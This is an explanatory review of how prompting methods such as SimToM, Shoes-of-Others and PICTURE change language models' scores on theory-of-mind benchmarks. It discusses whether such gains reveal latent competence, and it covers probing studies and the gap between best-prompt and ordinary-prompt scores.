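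Jung and colleagues also ran SimToM with GPT-4o on ToMi's false-belief questions. It scored 45.0%, about half the 90.4% GPT-4o scored with a zero-shot prompt. In Jeon and Lee's test, SimToM did better than the zero-shot prompt, scoring 88.1% against 80.2%. The answer format may be part of the reason. Jeon and Lee listed the two possible containers, whereas Jung and colleagues, in their published prompts, ask for the most detailed location possible. Either way, SimToM's benefit for a given model can depend on how researchers set up the test.

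### Shoes-of-Others prefilling: choosing the model's first words

Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, leave the story intact and supply the opening of the model's answer. For a question about Sally, the answer begins "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", and the model continues from there. Because the method deletes nothing from the story, it can also handle questions about emotions, desires and intentions in stories where nothing changes without a character's knowledge.

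The researchers tested it on such stories, using four-option questions from ToMATO and ToMBench. The table gives average accuracy on first-order questions.

| Model and test | Zero-shot | "Let's think step by step" as opening | Shoes-of-Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ToMATO | 54.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, ToMBench | 49.2% | 54.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, ToMATO | 81.4% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
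| Llama 3 70B, ToMBench | 66.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |

Much of the smaller model's gain came from starting the answer with any reasoning phrase. The larger model gained only about two points. Including the character's name mattered a great deal. When the phrase used "others' shoes" instead of the name, Llama 3 8B scored 29.4% on ToMATO, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the opening leads to reasoning that better matches the model's answer, but their evidence is mixed. GPT-4o mini, used as the judge, rated most pairs of explanations as ties. On ToMBench, it picked Llama 3 70B's step-by-step explanations more often than its Shoes-of-Others ones, although Shoes-of-Others led to more correct answers.

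Users cannot apply the method to OpenAI's models, because they cannot set the opening words of the models' answers. Putting the same sentence in the prompt did not help GPT-4o mini, whose first-order score stayed at about 77% on ToMATO and fell from 60.2% to 56.3% on ToMBench. The researchers did not compare the method directly with SimToM.

### PICTURE: stating what the character does not know

Jeon and Lee designed PICTURE to avoid deleting events. The model sees the full story and the question, states which events the character does and does not know about, and then reasons step by step. A separate call extracts the answer from that reasoning. On the radish story, GPT-3.5-Turbo went through all six events, wrote that Liam did not know about the last one, and answered "the crate".

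The idea is compatible with Jung and colleagues' finding that models struggle even when they know who perceived each event. A list of names leaves the model to infer what Liam missed, whereas PICTURE has the model write this down. In a preliminary test, Jeon and Lee put the character's name and "does not know that" before each event the character had missed. The models did much better on false-belief questions and no worse on true-belief ones.

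PICTURE also led to fewer mistakes than SimToM about what characters know. Jeon and Lee checked GPT-3.5-Turbo's output by hand on 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. With SimToM, the model treated events unknown to the character as known in 9 cases and known events as unknown in 15. With PICTURE, the counts were 1 and 3. Jeon and Lee attribute SimToM's errors to its strict output format, but PICTURE also shows the model the question from the start, which SimToM's filtering call does not.

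The table compares the methods on FANToM's multiple-choice belief questions.

| Method | GPT-3.5-Turbo, false belief | GPT-3.5-Turbo, true belief | GPT-4o, false belief | GPT-4o, true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.8% | 96.1% | 52.5% | 89.0% |
| Step-by-step instruction | 49.1% | 77.2% | 76.8% | 85.4% |
| SimToM | 27.0% | 91.8% | 79.6% | 84.5% |
| PICTURE | 58.1% | 77.6% | 91.5% | 79.6% |

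With PICTURE, GPT-4o scored 12 points higher than with SimToM on false-belief questions but 5 points lower on true-belief ones. On ToMi, however, its false-belief score rose only from 88.1% to 90.5%, while its true-belief score rose from 72.2% to 91.1%. PICTURE therefore did more on ToMi than make the model assume that characters are ignorant.

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, much of PICTURE's advantage over SimToM on FANToM came from step-by-step reasoning. Adding a step-by-step instruction to SimToM's answering call raised its false-belief score from 27.0% to 52.8%, compared with PICTURE's 58.1%. On BigToM, the same addition raised SimToM's score from 70.4% to 74.2%, only about a quarter of the way to PICTURE's 86.0%.

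The exact wording of PICTURE's instruction matters little. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored between 82.3% and 83.5% on ToMi's false-belief questions with six different phrasings. It scored 76.7% even when told to completely ignore what the character thinks, compared with 64.6% zero-shot. Some of the gain may therefore come from merely mentioning the character's thoughts alongside the rules about who knows what.

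In several of Jeon and Lee's results, SimToM did worse than a plain zero-shot prompt. With Gemma 3 12B, it scored 67.8% on BigToM's false-belief questions, compared with 75.8% for the plain prompt. With Llama 2 7B on FANToM, SimToM scored 13.0% and the plain prompt 15.3%.

Event hiding can still beat PICTURE. Agentic-ToM, in which the model calls separate tools to analyse each character's perspective, scored 64.5% on FANToM's false-belief questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo, about six points more than PICTURE. It needs more computation than PICTURE and did worse on ToMi and BigToM.

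Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. The newest are Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, two small models from 2025 that Jeon and Lee added as a check. PICTURE did better than SimToM with both. None of the experiments used a large reasoning model. Large reasoning models may gain less from these methods, since de Haan and colleagues found that such models sometimes take a character's perspective without being told to.

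## Whether a gain from prompting shows a latent ability

On ToMi's first-order false-belief questions, GPT-4 scored 2% with a zero-shot prompt and 95% with SimToM. One explanation is that GPT-4 already had a latent ability to take a character's perspective, meaning an ability that it has but doesn't show under an ordinary prompt.

### Competence and performance

The idea depends on Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows or is able to do, and performance, which is what it does in a given test. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made an error of performance, since she knows the past tense of "swim".

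Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines, as psychologists already do in infants and animals. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they expected things to fall. A chimpanzee's failure to speak might likewise come from its vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing removed the obstacle but didn't help much, the failure looked more like a lack of competence.

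A prompt can remove an obstacle to showing an ability, for example by making clear what form the answer should take. A puppet show can do the same for a baby, by testing whether the baby knows that objects fall without requiring skilled hands or telling the baby the answer. But a prompt can also supply some of the reasoning, and then a higher score is weaker evidence of the model's own ability.

### The argument for a latent ability

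The argument runs as follows:

1. The model's weights are the same under both prompts.
2. The better prompt did not supply the reasoning that was missing.
3. The model answered more questions correctly with the better prompt.
4. Therefore the model already had the ability.

Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, but that alone is weak evidence that the model already had the ability. A prompt containing the words "the answer is the basket" would also raise the score without changing the weights, and nobody would credit the model with theory of mind. Whether a gain shows a latent ability therefore depends on how much the prompt reveals about the answer, and the prompts in this field differ greatly in that respect.

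| Prompt | What it supplies | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instruction | Nothing about the story or about beliefs | All of the reasoning |
| Worked examples | A line of reasoning about other stories | Apply it to the new story |
| Instruction to filter | A plan: first find out what the character knows | Work out what the character knows, then answer |
| Reminder of the character's mental state | What the character knows | Work out what follows |
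| Story filtered by humans | Only the events the character knows about | Read off the answer |

The argument for a latent ability is strongest for the bare step-by-step instruction, which doesn't mention beliefs. It fails for the human-filtered stories, where GPT-3.5-Turbo's score of 96% shows only that it could find a location in a list that people had prepared. SimToM falls in between because its ToMi prompt includes rules about who knows what, which a program with no notion of belief could follow by deleting sentences.

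### Mary's mouldy crisps

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested several of these kinds of help on the same questions. Their test set has 1,147 two-sentence stories that take place in settings such as shops, hospitals and offices. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two options, so chance is 50%. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer, in this case, that Mary can't see into the closed can.

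GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the awareness questions correctly but did much worse on the other two.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | Predicting behaviour | Judging behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| General advice to consider everyone's mental state | 47.3% | 14.9% |
| Step-by-step instruction | 62.8% | 39.2% |
| Reminder of the model's own answer about awareness | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Step-by-step instruction plus advice to consider what each person is aware of | 87.4% | 86.7% |
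| The last two combined | 93.5% | 94.7% |

In one story, Emily hides a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control. The instruction produced more reasoning, but about the snake rather than what the neighbour knew. When advised to consider what each person was aware of, GPT-4o noted that the neighbour didn't know about the snake.

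Gu and colleagues first asked GPT-4o what Mary knew, then put its own answer into the prompt for the next question as a reminder. The model could work out that Mary was unaware of the mould, and with the reminder it could often use that fact to predict what she would do, but it rarely did so unaided. This is good evidence that part of the ability was latent. Whether all of it was latent depends partly on how theory of mind is defined, because the researchers did the step of noticing that Mary's ignorance mattered, which is arguably part of theory of mind.

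Like Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey's stories, SimpleToM lacks true-belief controls. The main character is unaware in every story, so a prompt that made a model always assume the character is unaware would raise all three scores. Gu and colleagues left out aware characters because a model can answer questions about them from the facts alone.

### Clever Hans and the case for instructions

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, object to prompts that guide a model too much. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from his owner. In their view, chain of thought and similar methods could help a model in the same way, by "essentially revealing the task structure". They accept that the most effective prompt may reveal latent capabilities, but they expect a model with theory of mind to succeed however the question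 is asked.

One reply is that people in experiments get help too. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, compared models with 40 people on a task that reverses the Sally-Anne test. Participants have to move objects and characters so that someone ends up with a particular belief, rather than say what a character believes. The people first had to complete two simple tasks of this kind, and those who failed were excluded. Slater and colleagues explain that a person might fail because of a confusing interface or an unsuitable device rather than a lack of theory of mind. GPT-5 was the only one of six models to outperform the people, although its results varied more with the story's setting. If human scores come only from people who have shown that they understand the task, it seems unfair to ask a model one question without any help and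 treat its failure as conclusive.

This reply justifies explaining the task to a model, but not solving part of it for the model. Nobody would give human participants a list of what each character knew and then call it a test of perspective-taking. A useful check is whether the same help would let someone without the ability pass. A person with no idea that Sally had beliefs would pass if told to name the place where the object was when Sally left, but not if told only to choose one of two boxes.

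### From accuracy to ability

Even if a prompt contains no hints about the answers, the score may rise because the model now gives a definite answer, which explains some of GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain in Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey's experiment. The model may also have picked up a template, such as "name the first location", that happens to fit the questions.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as having the ability. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that much of the dispute arises because it is unclear whether models should match people's behaviour or the computations behind it. If behaviour is enough, a model that reliably answers correctly with a certain prompt has the ability, at least with that prompt. If the computations matter, researchers must also rule out shortcuts.

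Altered stories can expose some shortcuts. In a story that Ullman took from Kosinski, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. Ullman then had both men come back and asked about Mark. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket, even though he had moved it himself.

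This alteration is useful because it makes the question no harder. Ullman compares a model that passes only the standard stories to a machine that gets 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails on 213 × 261, which suggests that it memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. The comparison is imperfect because a person who knows how to multiply might also get 213 × 261 wrong without a pencil. Working out Mark's belief requires no extra memory, so a performance limit is a poor explanation for getting it wrong. A model that always named the first location, whoever the question was about, would make this mistake.

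Shapira and colleagues extended Kosinski's stories with alterations like Ullman's. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects, but 0% when the containers were transparent and 0% when the object was "on" something instead of "in" it. The older Davinci-2 scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these alterations. A prompt could also produce near-perfect scores on standard stories alongside consistent errors on almost identical ones, so a gain should hold on altered stories before anyone calls it theory of mind. In Nickel and colleagues' tests, chain of thought raised scores on the unaltered stories but lowered them when "in" became "on".

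### What failure shows

Failure is also hard to interpret, because researchers can only try some of the possible prompts. With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4o still judged only 39.2% of SimpleToM's characters correctly, and a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that it could not make such judgments. Adding one more sentence of advice raised the figure to 86.7%. Very small changes to a prompt can also matter. In the story about the transparent bag of popcorn, Ullman found that an extra space in the prompt switched GPT-3.5's prediction of what Sam loves eating from popcorn to chocolate.

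But if researchers could blame every failure on the prompt, no result would count against a latent ability. Nim's case suggests that when a model keeps failing after they have removed the likely obstacles one by one, the more probable explanation is that it lacks the ability, although the failures don't prove this.

### Capacity limitation or latent competence

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested the two explanations against each other in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. The capacity-limitation hypothesis is that models lack some of the reasoning needed to infer a person's behaviour from their mental state. The latent-competence hypothesis is that models have the relevant social knowledge but don't apply it consistently.

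On SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. The table shows how different prompts affected Llama and two other models. The solved example is one behaviour question from a similar scenario, given with its answer but no reasoning.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, behaviour | Llama-3.1-8B, judgment | Qwen2.5-7B, behaviour | Qwen2.5-7B, judgment | GPT-oss-20B, behaviour | GPT-oss-20B, judgment |
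|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.9% | 26.2% | 50.7% | 74.0% | 69.6% | 3.1% |
| Step-by-step instruction | 32.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% | 74.4% | 71.8% | 8.0% |
| Reminder | 63.2% | 34.0% | 62.0% | 85.4% | 74.8% | 17.6% |
| Solved example | 66.0% | 14.0% | 60.5% | 45.4% | 73.4% | 26.8% |

The reminder more than doubled Llama's score for predicting behaviour, which is consistent with a latent ability. The solved example raised that score slightly further, but it cut Llama's judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%, and Qwen's judgment score fell even more. If the example had brought out a general ability to use what a character knows, judgments should also have improved. It seems more likely that Llama and Qwen learned something about answering behaviour questions.

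How researchers read the model's answers also matters. Saxena and colleagues scored each option by the probability the model assigned it, whereas Gu and colleagues had the model write an answer. With the reminder, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54.6% to 27.2% on judgments in Gu and colleagues' test, but it rose from 26.2% to 34.0% in Saxena and colleagues' test. The same kind of reminder thus appears to help or harm the same model depending on the set-up.

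The gains from solved examples were largest for Llama and Qwen on HiToM's nested-belief questions. The examples also helped on OpenToM, whose stories are about characters' preferences and the objects they move. In the main experiment, the examples were other questions about the same story. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the answers to these examples may contain facts relevant to the test question, and they ran a control with examples from other stories.

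| Model and test | Plain | Examples about the same story | Examples about other stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HiToM | 41.4% | 60.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HiToM | 40.7% | 60.6% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenToM | 42.5% | 56.4% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenToM | 40.5% | 60.4% | 42.3% |

Most of the gain disappeared in the control. On HiToM, Llama gained 19 points from examples about the same story but only 1 from examples about other stories. This comparison directly tests whether the prompt supplied what the model was missing, and on these two test sets the prompt apparently supplied much of it.

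Results from brief training on the same material support the same conclusion. Saxena and colleagues added a small set of weights, adjusted them for each question, and then reset them. On HiToM, training on the stories alone left Llama's score at 41.4%, while training on the solved questions raised it to 54.4%.

DynToM follows two characters through five scenes in which their beliefs, emotions and intentions change. For questions about these changes, the researchers gave the models a table of the correct mental states in every scene. Even so, Qwen got 42.2% of the whole test right, Llama got 22.0%, and GPT-oss got 14.5%, close to the chance level of about 14%. This looks like a limit on the models' ability, since they no longer had to work out the mental states. But Llama scored higher, at 30.4%, with a few solved questions from other stories than with the full table, so it may have had as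 much trouble with the table as with the reasoning.

Saxena and colleagues caution that when a better prompt corrects a model's errors, this does not prove that the model had already encoded all the knowledge it needed, and that persistent errors do not prove an intrinsic deficit. Elsewhere they say the ability to apply theory of mind is more often latent than absent, a stronger claim than the control with other stories supports. They tested only multiple-choice questions and models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

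Larger models also show a gap on SimpleToM. GPT-5, which Gu and colleagues added in a later version of their paper, scored 98.5% on awareness, 64.4% on behaviour and 40.0% on judgment. DeepSeek's R1 did better on the last two, with 73.8% and 65.8%. Neither reasoning model received a reminder, so the results don't show how much of the gap a prompt could close.

### Beliefs inside the model

A model's answers are indirect evidence of what it has inferred. Some researchers instead examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a character's belief is true or false. If a probe predicted this correctly when the model answered incorrectly, that would be the most direct sign of a latent ability.

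*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) reports that linear probes could read belief status from the perspectives of different agents in a model's activations. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations along the directions the probes had found. The models' theory-of-mind scores changed greatly, which suggests that the models use this information when they answer.

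In *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) tested how prompts affect these representations. Other people's beliefs could be probed more accurately in larger models and in fine-tuned ones. Probe accuracy also changed with the prompt, even when the new prompt should have made the reasoning easier. This complicates the argument for a latent ability. Since the representation depends on the prompt, a better prompt may lead the model to form a representation of Sally's belief that it would not have formed otherwise, rather than only help it report one it already had.

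The researchers could also improve answers by steering the activations directly, without a probe. This shows that the unchanged weights can support better answers than the plain prompt produces. But steering, like a prompt, adds something from outside the model, and the researchers chose the steering direction.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asks models to list what every character believes. These lists are easier to inspect than activations, but writing them is still a form of performance. A model can also answer a question correctly while listing mistaken beliefs. In the paper's example, Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket after Bob has left. The model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but it lists Bob as thinking that Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob did not see the move, so he should think Alice believes it is in the box. Across 895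 stories, the best model's lists scored 61.6% on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect beliefs. That figure is hard to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and a model may use beliefs that it fails to list.

### Best-prompt and ordinary-prompt scores

To find out what a model can do, testers should report its score with the best prompt they found and state what that prompt supplied. They should choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another, since a prompt chosen for its high score on one set will usually score lower on others. To find out how the model will perform for its users, they need its score with an ordinary prompt.

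GPT-4o predicted behaviour on SimpleToM correctly 93.5% of the time with the most helpful prompt and 49.5% with the plain one. A developer who writes an assistant's instructions can include the advice about awareness and ask the extra question, so the higher figure may be the relevant one. Gu and colleagues give an example where the lower figure matters. Matt, a professional athlete, regularly eats at a restaurant whose burgers contain a banned growth hormone. His AI assistant has read complaints about this, assumes that Matt knows too and expects him to refuse the burger, so it does not warn him. Matt can't prompt it to consider what he doesn't know, because he is unaware that there is a problem.
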